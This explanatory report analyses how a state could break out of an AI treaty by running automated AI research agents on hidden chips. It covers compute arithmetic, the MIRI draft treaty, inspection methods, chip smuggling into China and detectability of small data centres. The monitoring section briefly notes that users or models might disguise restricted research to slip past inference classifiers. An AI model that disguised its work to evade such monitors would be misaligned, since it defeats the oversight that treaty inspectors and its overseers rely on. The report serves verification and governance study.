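# Covert automated AI research on hidden chips as a way to break out of an AI treaty

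## What the research route is and how its compute is counted

Researchers have proposed international treaties that would stop states and companies from developing AI beyond some level of capability until they can do so safely. These proposals usually start with controls on AI chips, the processors used to train and run AI models, because only a few companies make the most advanced chips and inspectors can in principle count them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) contains a draft treaty that restricts research as well as chips.

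A state could sign an AI treaty, declare most of its chips to the inspectors and hide the rest. It could then use the hidden chips for a covert project to develop the AI that the treaty forbids. Breakout, a term from nuclear arms control, means reaching the forbidden capability before the other parties can detect the attempt and respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of a pause between two rival countries, uses the term "response window" for the time the other side has to act on a secret advance.

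### Two routes to breakout

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a computer adjusts during training. In the first stage, pretraining, it adjusts them until the model is good at predicting the text in an enormous collection. Inference means running the finished model, for instance to answer a question or write a program. Training a leading model uses tens of thousands of chips for months, while inference for one user takes a tiny fraction of that.

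In the pretraining route to breakout, the project uses known training methods, gathers the data, and assembles enough hidden chips to match or exceed a frontier run, meaning a run on the scale of those behind the leading models. The chips then work on that one job for months. They can be spread across many sites. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, worry about a violator who links many distant clusters of 5,000 chips each, and they think a state could probably hide each cluster if it already had the chips. The known algorithms determine how much computation the project needs, and spreading the work over many sites does not reduce that amount.

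On the research route, the project first tries to find ways to train the forbidden model with less compute. It starts with a model that is already good at AI research. The state may have built one before the treaty, or it may use an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. It may also steal one. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, doubts that corporate security would hold against a well-resourced state. The project then runs many copies of the model on its hidden chips as research agents. Each agent proposes a change to the way models learn, writes the code, launches a trial training run and reads the results. Most trials are small. Promising ideas are tested again in larger trials, because people in the industry report that many ideas that do well in small experiments disappoint at scale. Finally, the project trains the forbidden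 model with the methods that still worked in the larger trials.

The project hopes to make algorithmic progress, which means reaching the same capability with less computation. The efficiency gain, *g*, is the factor by which the new methods reduce the computation needed. If *g* is 10, a training run that used to need a hundred thousand chips for a month needs ten thousand chips for a month.

None of this strictly requires AI agents, since human researchers have always made algorithmic progress. Agents matter to treaty designers because they reduce the number of people who must know about a covert project. Scher puts the number of people relevant to frontier AI development at thousands or tens of thousands, few enough for intelligence services to watch. A covert project needs some of those people as well as chips until models can do the research themselves, after which compute alone is enough.

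### From chips to operations

Researchers measure a training run by its total FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it uses. Because chips vary in speed, analysts count them in H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used data-centre chip. Calculating FLOP from chips requires three numbers.

The peak speed of an H100 is about 10^15 operations per second (more exactly 9.89 × 10^14) in 16-bit arithmetic, a number format common in training. No real job reaches the peak, because the processor spends much of its time idle while data arrives from memory or from other chips. Utilization is the share of the peak that goes into useful arithmetic, and 40% is a reasonable figure for a well-run training job. A month of 30 days has about 2.6 million seconds. So one H100e working for one month, an H100e-month, delivers

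10^15 × 0.4 × 2.6 million ≈ 10^21 FLOP.

By this conversion, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes 100,000 H100e-months, such as 100,000 chips for one month or about 8,300 for a year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives a median estimate of 1.74 million H100e for OpenAI's compute use at the end of 2025. At 40% utilization, a fleet of that size would finish the run in under two days. A covert project with a few thousand chips would need more than a year, which is the basic reason to look for better algorithms first.

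The figure of 10^21 is rounded and could be too high or too low. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume a utilization of 15% to 35% for pretraining on the H800, a variant of the H100 with slower memory and slower links between chips. On that assumption, a month's work comes to between 4 × 10^20 and 9 × 10^20 FLOP. They expect lower utilization in experiments than in final runs, since researchers lose chip time to failed jobs, debugging and gaps between runs. The figure could also be too low, because Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the world's AI hardware, defines the H100e by operations in 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs about twice as fast as 16-bit. A project that trained in 8-bit could therefore get up to twice as many operations out of each chip.

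H100e is a worse guide to how many research agents a chip can host. Inference depends heavily on how fast a chip moves data as well as how fast it calculates, and these two speeds have improved unevenly in newer chips. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity for running agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Two hidden stocks with the same H100e count could support quite different numbers of agents if one has newer chips.

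### What the research route has to pay for

The research route uses compute to run the agents, their experiments, and the final training run. All three share the same hidden chips, so a chip running an agent is not available for an experiment.

Write *C* for the compute that the pretraining route needs, *A* for the agents and *E* for the experiments. The final run on the research route costs *C*/*g*, and the whole route costs *A* + *E* + *C*/*g*. It is cheaper than the pretraining route only if

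*A* + *E* < *C* × (1 − 1/*g*).

If *g* is 2, the project saves compute as long as agents and experiments together use less than half of what the big run would have used. If *g* is 10, they can use up to nine tenths. Raising *g* further barely increases the permitted research budget, which can never exceed *C*, but it keeps shrinking the final run. For a state with few chips, the size of the final run may matter more than the total, because that run is one large job that the state has to finish before anyone notices.

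*A*, the compute that runs the agents, is only part of the total. The rest is easy to overlook because the agents are the new element and their compute is the part that an ordinary user of AI sees. Inference also takes relatively few chips. If one chip could host even one agent, a thousand hidden chips could stand in for a thousand researchers working around the clock. Someone who counted only *A* could then easily conclude that a thousand chips are enough to match the output of a large laboratory.

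Spending at actual laboratories suggests otherwise. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that only 9.6% of it went into the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for trial runs at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models that the company never released. The final-run share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies. People did most of the thinking at OpenAI in 2024, and the compute budget did not include their salaries. Replacing them with agents would have added the cost of running the agents to that budget without removing the existing expenses.

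These shares do not apply directly to a covert project. They are measured in dollars, and a dollar spent on experiments buys fewer useful operations than a dollar spent on final training. A commercial laboratory also explores products and directions that a project with a single goal could skip. And a project that starts behind the frontier can copy what others have published, so it would need fewer experiments. Denain and Wu looked for that effect in their data and found it at MiniMax but not clearly at Z.ai, and three companies are too few to settle the question. Still, an estimate of the research route that counts only the compute for running the agents probably leaves out most of the total.

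The count of hidden compute can also leave out the final training run. Scher expects that a violator with small secret sites would be tempted to do the research there and then train on large declared clusters, because training needs so much compute. Inspectors could counter this by reviewing the code that runs on declared clusters for unfamiliar methods. If they do, the project has to fit the final run onto its hidden chips as well.

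### How much missing compute matters

No inspectorate can account for every chip, so treaty designers have to decide how many missing chips they can tolerate. Nuclear inspectors have had an answer to the same question for nuclear material since the 1970s. The 2022 edition of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) *Safeguards Glossary* defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which inspectors cannot rule out that a state could make a nuclear explosive. This amount is 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235), or 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in uranium below that enrichment.

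Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, says it is a mistake to read these numbers, as people often do, as the least material that makes a bomb. A significant quantity includes an allowance for material lost in manufacture and is different from a critical mass, the smallest amount that sustains a chain reaction. It is also not a safe lower limit. The US Department of Energy, which makes different assumptions about the adversary, uses 4 kilograms of plutonium. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, recounts that an advisory group proposed the values in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning inspections. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, later argued for cutting the figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium about eightfold, he writes. The values have not changed, partly because of cost.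 Moore estimates that halving the plutonium figure would mean inspecting about twice as often, at an agency already short of money.

Along with the quantity, the IAEA estimates the time a prepared state would need to turn the material into weapon components. The estimate is 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal and one to three months for plutonium still inside spent reactor fuel. Inspectors have to check material more often when it can be converted faster.

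For AI, the significant quantity is the amount of unaccounted compute at which inspectors can no longer rule out a violation. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, suggests that data centres could file hardware inventory reports modelled on the itemised lists of material that nuclear facilities submit, although she rates the idea as hard to carry out until a central verification body exists. Small errors in large inventories are a problem in both fields. By Cochran's figures, measurement error at even a pilot-scale plant that separates plutonium from spent fuel can reach half to one significant quantity a year. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's cumulative stock of AI compute at more than 15 million H100e. One per cent of that is 150,000 H100e, enough to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about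 three weeks.

How large a gap is tolerable depends on what the treaty's parties fear. If they fear a secret training run of 10^26 FLOP within a year, the significant quantity is about 8,300 H100e, so missing a stray rack of servers is tolerable. If they fear secret research, the significant quantity is much smaller. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 past improvements to pretraining and found that developers could still have made half of them under a cap of eight H100s. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size worldwide.

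Eight chips is too strict a standard, though, for much the same reason that a significant quantity of nuclear material is not the same as a critical mass. To break out, a covert project would need many improvements, agents to look for them, larger trials to confirm them and chips for the final run. Treaty designers need the total compute for all of these, which must be well above eight H100e and may be well below 8,300.

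The nuclear analogy fails in two ways that matter for setting the figure. A bomb uses up its plutonium, whereas a chip keeps computing, so a tolerance stated in chips means little without a time period. If inspectors find 8,000 hidden chips after three months, those chips have done a quarter of the work they would have done in a year. Gan shows that the time available can also shrink. In a worked example with assumed values, compute keeps doubling every six months during the pause. A country six months behind would need 12 months to catch up with a halted leader at the start of the pause, but under 6 months two years later.

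The other difference is that the plutonium needed for a given weapon changes slowly, while the compute needed for a given capability falls with every algorithmic advance, including secret ones. Suppose inspectors set their tolerance at 8,300 H100e on the day of signing. A covert project that then achieved a tenfold efficiency gain could do the same forbidden training with 830 H100e. The inspectors would have to lower their tolerance to match, but they would not know about the gain unless they had access to the project's models or a source inside it.

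## A draft treaty that caps training and bans research

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* offers a worked example for treaty designers who want to know how many missing chips they can tolerate. Its four drafters work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, which wants governments to postpone the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. In their draft, the United States and China lead a coalition of states and each have a veto, and a technical body coordinates the inspections.

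| Activity | Rule in the draft |
| --- | --- |
| Training a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Training between 10^22 FLOP and those limits | Needs advance approval and monitoring |
| Training below 10^22 FLOP | Free |
| Keeping more than 16 H100e together | Only at a declared site |
| Research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train | Monitored or banned |

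The ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and the drafters count between 50 and 100 models above the ceiling by mid-2025. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that the treaty limits training compute because inspectors can estimate it before a run starts, while developers learn what a model can do only after training it, which may be too late. Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would need, so MIRI chose a limit below the current frontier.

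A low training cap can also be broken with fewer hidden chips. A training run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 83 H100e for a year, compared with 8,300 for a run of 10^26 FLOP.

The draft treaty separately limits the post-training of existing models, which is the further training that developers give a model after pretraining to make it better at particular kinds of work. The weights of many strong models are already public, and the drafters see no way to stop people from running them, but they think a treaty can still stop large modifications. This limit matters early on the research route, because a project might first want to turn a general open-weight model into a better research agent.

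The limit on clusters supports the limits on training. A group of chips must be kept at a declared site if its computing power or memory exceeds that of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Chips count as one group if they are in the same place, if the links between machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they share a job over a network. States have 120 days to move all groups above this limit to declared sites and to hand over a register of chips, which they must then update every 90 days. Smaller groups can stay where they are. The drafters chose 16 partly because very few individuals own that many chips and partly because they expect smaller clusters to be too hard to find.

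The limit of 16 H100s for an undeclared cluster was also chosen to fit the training thresholds. With 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilization, 16 H100s reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24 FLOP in two years. With 16-bit arithmetic and 40% utilization, the larger run takes more than five years. Someone with an undeclared cluster of this size could therefore do a run that requires approval without getting it, but a banned run would be impractical.

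### Why the draft restricts research

A cap on training operations limits capability only as long as algorithms stay the same. The drafters use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, and MIRI adds that newer data point to a faster fall. At threefold a year, a model that takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train today would fit under the ceiling of 10^24 in less than six years. Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years' progress at the average rate.

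Research would also be easy under a cap, since most trial runs are small. Anyone may do training runs below 10^22 FLOP without telling the inspectors, and the cap applies to each run separately. The draft's definition of a training run includes large hyperparameter searches, in which a developer trains many versions of a model to find the best settings. But a project that tests a hundred different ideas does a hundred separate runs, and each can be well below the threshold.

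Article VIII of the draft is meant to close this gap. It restricts research on training methods that would make general-purpose AI significantly more capable or dramatically cheaper to train. It also restricts research on training across scattered sites and on better AI chips and how to make them. A division of the technical body classifies restricted research as either controlled, which may continue under monitoring, or prohibited, which states may not fund, host, teach or publish. Research on applications such as medical diagnosis stays legal. The drafters concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", and they leave the exact boundary to the technical body.

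To check compliance, inspectors would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in organisations that used to develop AI. These measures suit research done by people. The draft lets everyone keep running models that existed before the treaty, and the drafters admit that inspectors would find it much harder to rule out dangerous inference than to rule out training. Training, at least with the algorithms of 2025, needs far more traffic between chips than inference does, so slow cables can effectively confine a cluster to inference, but they would not stop a model on that cluster from designing a better training method.

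The drafters accepted this weakness because, in August 2025, it was not obvious that existing models were capable enough for it to matter. They warned that once a model could substantially automate AI development, a treaty would also need controls on inference, which would be more invasive. Less than a year later Scher, one of the four drafters, expected AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement came into force. In that case, a treaty would have to include those controls from the start.

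### Two thousand years on 16 chips

In an online discussion of the draft, one reader objected that a limit of 16 H100s is needlessly strict. The largest training runs take about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. At 50% utilization, 16 H100s perform 8 × 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so the run would take

5 × 10^26 ÷ (8 × 10^15) ≈ 6.25 × 10^10 seconds,

or about 2,000 years. Current frontier models have not caused a catastrophe, the reader argued, so a treaty could safely let an unmonitored cluster take 50 years to produce one. Allowing for a tenfold improvement in algorithms, that works out at about 64 H100s. The reader added that a frontier run would not even fit into the memory of 16.

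One of the drafters replied that the draft's ceiling is 10^24 FLOP, not 5 × 10^26, and that a violator would probably train in 8-bit arithmetic. The lower ceiling cuts the 2,000 years to four, and 8-bit arithmetic halves that to two, which is the drafters' own figure. On the same assumptions, a cluster of 64 H100s would reach the ceiling in six months. The two sides therefore agree about the chips but disagree about how large a training run is dangerous.

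Both calculations assume that the cluster is used for one enormous run, but a research project would use it for many small ones. In a year, 16 H100e deliver 192 H100e-months, or about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP. That is a tiny fraction of a frontier run, but it is enough for 190 separate trials of 10^21 FLOP each, and about half of the past improvements that Barnett catalogued took no more than 10^21 FLOP in total. Trials of different ideas also do not need fast links between them, so restrictions on networking hinder research less than they hinder a single large run.

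The tenfold allowance for better algorithms is the weakest part of the objection, because the purpose of covert research is to exceed any such allowance. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year for seven years, the total gain would be about 2,200-fold. The same 16 chips could then finish the 2,000-year run in 11 months, if the model fit in their memory.

A project with 16 chips could not sustain the threefold rate alone, because that rate took a whole industry with thousands of researchers and far more compute for experiments. Scher informally guesses that criminalization would cut the world's total effort on frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. A single cluster of the permitted size is thus a poor base for breakout, although it is good enough for useful research. The danger comes from a state that has many such clusters, or one hidden site many times larger.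 Raising the limit to 64 chips would quadruple what each undeclared cluster could contribute.

MIRI does not expect inspectors to find every cluster of 16 H100s. It describes the thresholds as a gamble that 10^24 FLOP is too little to train a superintelligence with the algorithms and data that exist at signing. A second gamble is that illicit research after signing will not find a way to train one with 10^22 FLOP, the level below which inspectors do not look at the training code. Large covert clusters would remain a problem even if both gambles succeeded.

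### How inspectors could check a research ban

Scher's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* considers three kinds of violator. The first is a state with a secret project and perhaps secret data centres. The second is an established developer such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, which inspectors know about and which generally obeys the law. The third is a rogue academic or small group, who would make slow progress, if any, without a wholly new approach to AI. Covert automated research on hidden chips falls under the first kind, and inspectors may not know that the project exists.

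Scher lists 28 ways to check or support a research ban. Twelve apply to organisations that have declared themselves. Inspectors could station auditors there, have an AI system review all the code, or test new models for unexplained gains in capability. Another five apply to declared chips. Three more are meant to stop research-capable models, algorithms and data from being built or spreading, and the remaining eight are for covert projects.

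Nearly all of the eight methods depend on people with inside knowledge. Scher puts whistleblowers first and suggests paying them, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. The commission gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A treaty could also promise asylum to a whistleblower's family. Inspectors could interview scientists and officials, or search a site at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand such searches, but none ever has. Intelligence services would have less evidence to work with than they had for past weapons programmes, because chips and data centres are the only ingredient of AI research with a notable physical footprint, and research needs relatively few of them.

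Scher argues that automation both hinders and helps inspectors. AI systems are easy to copy and much harder to detect than human researchers. But inspectors can watch an AI system far more closely than they could decently or legally watch a person. They could record everything it reads and writes without violating anyone's privacy at home.

Inspectors can record an AI system's work only on hardware they have access to, so hidden chips deprive them of most of the advantage that automated research would otherwise give them. Automation would still make a covert project just as much harder to detect through its staff. The project would need people to obtain the chips, maintain the site and give the orders, but they need not be the well-known specialists whose careers an intelligence service can follow.

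A treaty could try to prevent the creation of models that can do AI research. Scher gives the example of a rule that limits code to 5% of a model's training data and requires the finished model to score poorly on tests of AI research. The rule would come too late for any capable model that a state already had when it signed. Evaluators also cannot currently prove that a model lacks an ability, since a low score may only mean that they failed to elicit it.

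### Monitoring what models do on declared chips

Scher proposes monitoring inference on models that can already do research. Automated classifiers would check a model's prompts, tool use and output, and flag work on restricted research. Many AI companies already run similar classifiers to catch other forbidden uses, so adding AI research would be fairly easy. Proving to foreign inspectors that the classifiers monitor everything would be much harder. Users or models might also disguise restricted research as something permitted.

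Even a perfect classifier can classify only what runs on monitored chips. Scher concludes that the method would give high confidence only if inspectors monitored virtually all the relevant clusters, because inference requires relatively few chips. Monitoring 99% of the world's chips would not catch 99% of the illicit research, because a violator would do the research on the other 1%. The treaty's drafters make a related point about locating chips, writing that "risk derives from the absolute number of unmonitored chips", not just from their share of the total.

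Reviews of training code depend less on monitoring every cluster, because only the largest clusters could handle a very large final training run. AI agents and small trials fit on small clusters, so inspectors cannot stop research by watching only the large ones. Scher names secret data centres as the hardest challenge for a research ban, and none of the five methods for declared chips applies to them.

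### A treaty that covers only declared training runs

Monitoring all inference would give foreign inspectors, or at least their software, a view into companies, ministries and armed forces. In *Proving the Negative*, an article on the military affairs site War on the Rocks, Daley (2026) doubts that states would easily accept even much less intrusive monitoring. Daley recalls that in the 1963 negotiations over a complete ban on nuclear tests, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the one kind that inspectors could not reliably verify from a distance.

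Daley's reference case for AI is a modest agreement in which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation on covered chips. A run above that amount would be a violation if undeclared, but could otherwise go ahead under monitoring, however capable the resulting model. The purpose is to give each side warning of the other's very large runs while both continue to develop AI. Daley thinks such a bargain is plausible only if neither side expects a small lead to turn into a lasting monopoly.

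Under this agreement the research route would be mostly legal. Suppose the two countries set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP. A laboratory whose next model needs 5 × 10^26 FLOP with known methods would have to declare the run. If its agents first found methods more than five times as efficient, the run would fall below the threshold and the laboratory could train the same model without declaring it. It would have no reason to hide the research chips from the treaty's inspectors. Daley treats this as a separate problem from finding secret clusters, since better algorithms can let a compliant run produce what the threshold was meant to prevent.

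The draft agreement deals with that difficulty by banning the research, but enforcing the ban requires monitoring laboratories and, increasingly, inference. Daley describes how demands for such access can escalate. A state that fears espionage restricts what inspectors may see, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Domestic opponents of the treaty use that doubt to demand stricter checks, and stricter checks make the fear of espionage worse. Monitoring would have to reveal only whether a state complies, and Daley calls it conjecture whether anyone can achieve this against a determined state. Scher's proposal to have automated systems report only apparent violations to human reviewers is a step in that direction, though the state under inspection would still have to trust the software.

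### Official steps by the United States and China

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, but as of early December 2026 they have announced nothing close to either design. At a summit in Beijing in May, they agreed to open new talks on AI safety, according to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). The first dialogue took place in September as part of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The former US officials whom Chow cites liked the idea because talks could reveal China's advances and vulnerabilities. In Daley's account, that kind of benefit makes the other side wary of inspections.

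Later that month, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments established a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to set up a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The American text uses the name "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but "super intelligence" is Donald Trump's preferred name for AI in general, and the Chinese text uses "AI". Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, note that the visit ended without a formal agreement on AI.

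Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reports an understanding on basic safety measures. Trump spoke against global rules that could constrain AI the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The most specific commitment was that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, which US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed to (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) found that neither government had explained by 28 November how that would work. None of these announcements obliges either country to declare a training run or to let the other count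 its chips.

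## How many chips a state could keep hidden

No AI treaty has been in force, so nobody has tested how many chips a state could hide from treaty inspectors. The closest evidence comes from chip smuggling into China and from attempts by outside researchers to work out who owns the world's AI chips and where they are.

### Smuggling to China

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but many have reached Chinese buyers anyway. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to about 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's AI compute and about a third of China's.

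Epoch AI estimated how many chips were smuggled into China in two ways, from the number diverted from the legal supply chain and from the number resold in China. The two estimates should roughly agree, because a smuggled chip has to go through both steps. For the first, Epoch AI collected indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025, which allege that nearly 300,000 H100e in total were diverted or went missing. Two cases make up almost 90% of this. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, or about 141,000 H100e. In the other, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted about 86,000 at the company's sites. Courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations.

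The researchers then lowered the figure to account for false allegations and chips that never arrived, and raised it to account for undetected smuggling. The last adjustment matters most. They assume that between 10% and 80% of diverted compute has been detected, with a median of 25%, partly because investigators detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. If the full 300,000 H100e had reached China, the total would be 375,000 at a detection rate of 80% and 3 million at a rate of 10%. After all the adjustments, the median estimate of diverted compute is 530,000 H100e.

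Epoch AI's resale estimate multiplies the number of vendors in China by the number of chips each sells. It assumes 38 to 150 vendors in 2024, most of them selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year, and adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. This method gives a median of 700,000. Epoch AI blended the two simulations to get its final figure of 660,000. The simulations roughly agree, but this is only weak evidence that they are right, since both rely partly on the same press reports.

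Later evidence also suggests that smuggling is large and mostly undetected. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. C4ADS (2026), an American group that investigates illicit trade, searched procurement and shipping records for restricted Nvidia chips. It found 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million and 56 chips bought by Chinese universities and research institutes. These amounts are tiny compared with the billions in the trade data, and C4ADS expects its count to be far too low.

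Hiding chips from treaty inspectors would be different from smuggling them into China. The United States was trying to stop chips at the border and had no inspectors inside China looking for those that got through. Reselling them is legal in China, so vendors could advertise. In July 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that more than 70 distributors were offering them on online marketplaces. Under a treaty, China would have to declare these chips, and every vendor and buyer would be a possible witness. The chips also have many owners, and a covert project would first have to get the chips from them. One vendor told the *New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time.

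A government has advantages that smugglers lack, however, including secrecy laws and control over who enters its facilities. Smuggling also breaks the sales record that inspectors would otherwise use to trace a chip from the factory to its current owner. The estimate is therefore better evidence of how much compute can drop out of the records than of how much a state could gather in secret. A covert project would need only a small part of the estimated compute. Completing a run of 10^26 FLOP in a year takes 8,300 H100e, which is 1.3% of Epoch AI's central estimate.

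### Chips with no known owner

*How to Catch a GPU*, by Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) of the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, estimates how many of the world's AI chips outsiders could not trace. It uses ownership data from Epoch AI, which had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to a named company. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million to Chinese owners as a group and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of this remainder too. They infer that "on the order of a million" chips are unaccounted for, and treat that number as a rough upper limit on the largest possible hidden cluster.

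The paper calls these units chips, but they appear to be H100e. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) says Google's 5 million H100e are about a quarter of the world total, which gives the same total of about 20 million.

The figure of one million is a judgement about how much would remain untraced after further work, and it could easily be too high. According to Epoch AI, the unnamed owners are largely smaller cloud companies, government-backed projects, businesses and research laboratories. One of them, the cloud company CoreWeave, had 850 megawatts (MW) of data centres in operation. At Koopmanschap and Barten's conversion of about one kilowatt per H100e, CoreWeave alone would hold a quarter of the 3.36 million. Inspectors with access to Nvidia's order books could identify many owners that a research group using public sources cannot.

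Knowing who owns a chip is not enough to know where it is. Epoch AI has matched about 15% of the world's chips to particular data centres, though it looked only for the largest centres.

Treaty designers should not add the million to the 660,000 smuggled H100e. Smugglers usually obtain chips through a company outside China, so most of the smuggled chips are probably already among the 3.36 million. Both figures also describe a world without a treaty. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives a lower range, 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's compute, for a covert Chinese effort that begins a year before a deal. This range comes from a reader's quotation under *Additional research for Plan A*.

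### How small a site can be before inspectors miss it

If the records do not lead to the chips, inspectors can look for the building. A data centre uses a lot of electricity and must shed nearly all of it as heat, so its power use and cooling equipment are the main signs visible from outside. Koopmanschap and Barten show that both become less distinctive as the site gets smaller.

| Size of site | Power | Cooling equipment | How common such sites are |
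| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant, unusual on so small a building | 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above this power |
| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Air-cooled units like those on hospitals and hotels | Between 1,325 and 30,000 data centres above this power |
| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning, found on 43% of US commercial buildings | 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above this power, and millions of other businesses with similar loads |

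They conclude that sites are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100e and that smaller ones are much harder to detect. The main test behind this figure used a program by Joshua Clymer that looks for data centres in satellite images. The program found every site in its sample above 10 MW and missed all four below that, the largest of which drew 3.2 MW.

Koopmanschap and Barten warn that the 10,000 figure rests on this single open-source analysis. The analysis shows that outsiders can find sites of that size, but it does not establish the smallest detectable site. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller ones. The figure also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a state is trying to hide one, they cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, though they consider a site at the upper end difficult to conceal.

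*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* gives somewhat more optimistic estimates. It describes sites of 100,000 chips as easy to find and sites of 10,000 as probably "relatively easy". It leaves open how hard it would be to find sites of 1,000, and says that sites of fewer than 100 would be hard to find. But it assumes that domestic authorities would use their own powers to help the inspectors search for smaller sites, whereas the authorities of a state with a covert project would obstruct the search.

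Whether a missed site matters depends on the treaty's threshold. A site with 10,000 H100e, the limit of reliable detection, would need ten months for a training run of 10^26 FLOP but only three days to reach the draft treaty's ceiling of 10^24. A site with 1,000 H100e would reach that ceiling in a month, and one with 100 would reach it in ten months. A site much too small to be noticed from the air could therefore use known methods to complete a training run that the draft forbids.

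The limit in H100e will also rise as chips improve, because observers see a site's power use and heat, not its computing performance. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses an estimate that computing performance per watt grows about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, a 10 MW site with chips two years newer than the H100 would hold about 25,000 H100e and look much the same from outside as a 10 MW site with H100s.

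### Why research can use smaller sites

A large pretraining run needs fast connections because its chips must repeatedly synchronize their copies of the model. In the usual method, each group of chips processes a different part of the training data and calculates a gradient, a list of how every parameter should change. The groups then combine their gradients and update the model, which completes one step. If the model has 100 billion parameters and each entry in the gradient takes two bytes, one gradient is 200 gigabytes. A link of 25 gigabits per second, the draft treaty's limit between machines, would take 64 seconds to carry it. A training run takes many thousands of steps, so without special methods the chips would sit idle much of the time.

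A research agent sends out far less data, perhaps a few hundred bytes of text and code a second. A large model needs fast links among the chips that host one copy of it, because its parameters are divided between them, but separate copies hardly need to communicate. The idea of using slow cables to confine a cluster to inference relies on this difference. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of groups of 128 chips with fast internal links and an outside connection that can carry generated text but not gradients.

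Small experiments also need little communication between sites, because each one's gradients stay within the group of chips running it and only code and results have to be sent elsewhere. A covert project could therefore run agents and small experiments at sites of a hundred chips or fewer with little loss of efficiency. A single large training run loses more efficiency when its chips are far apart. Completing 10^26 FLOP in three months takes about 33,000 H100e, which would be well above Koopmanschap and Barten's limit if they were all at one site. If the same chips ran agents and small experiments instead, they could be spread across sites that are each far below the limit.

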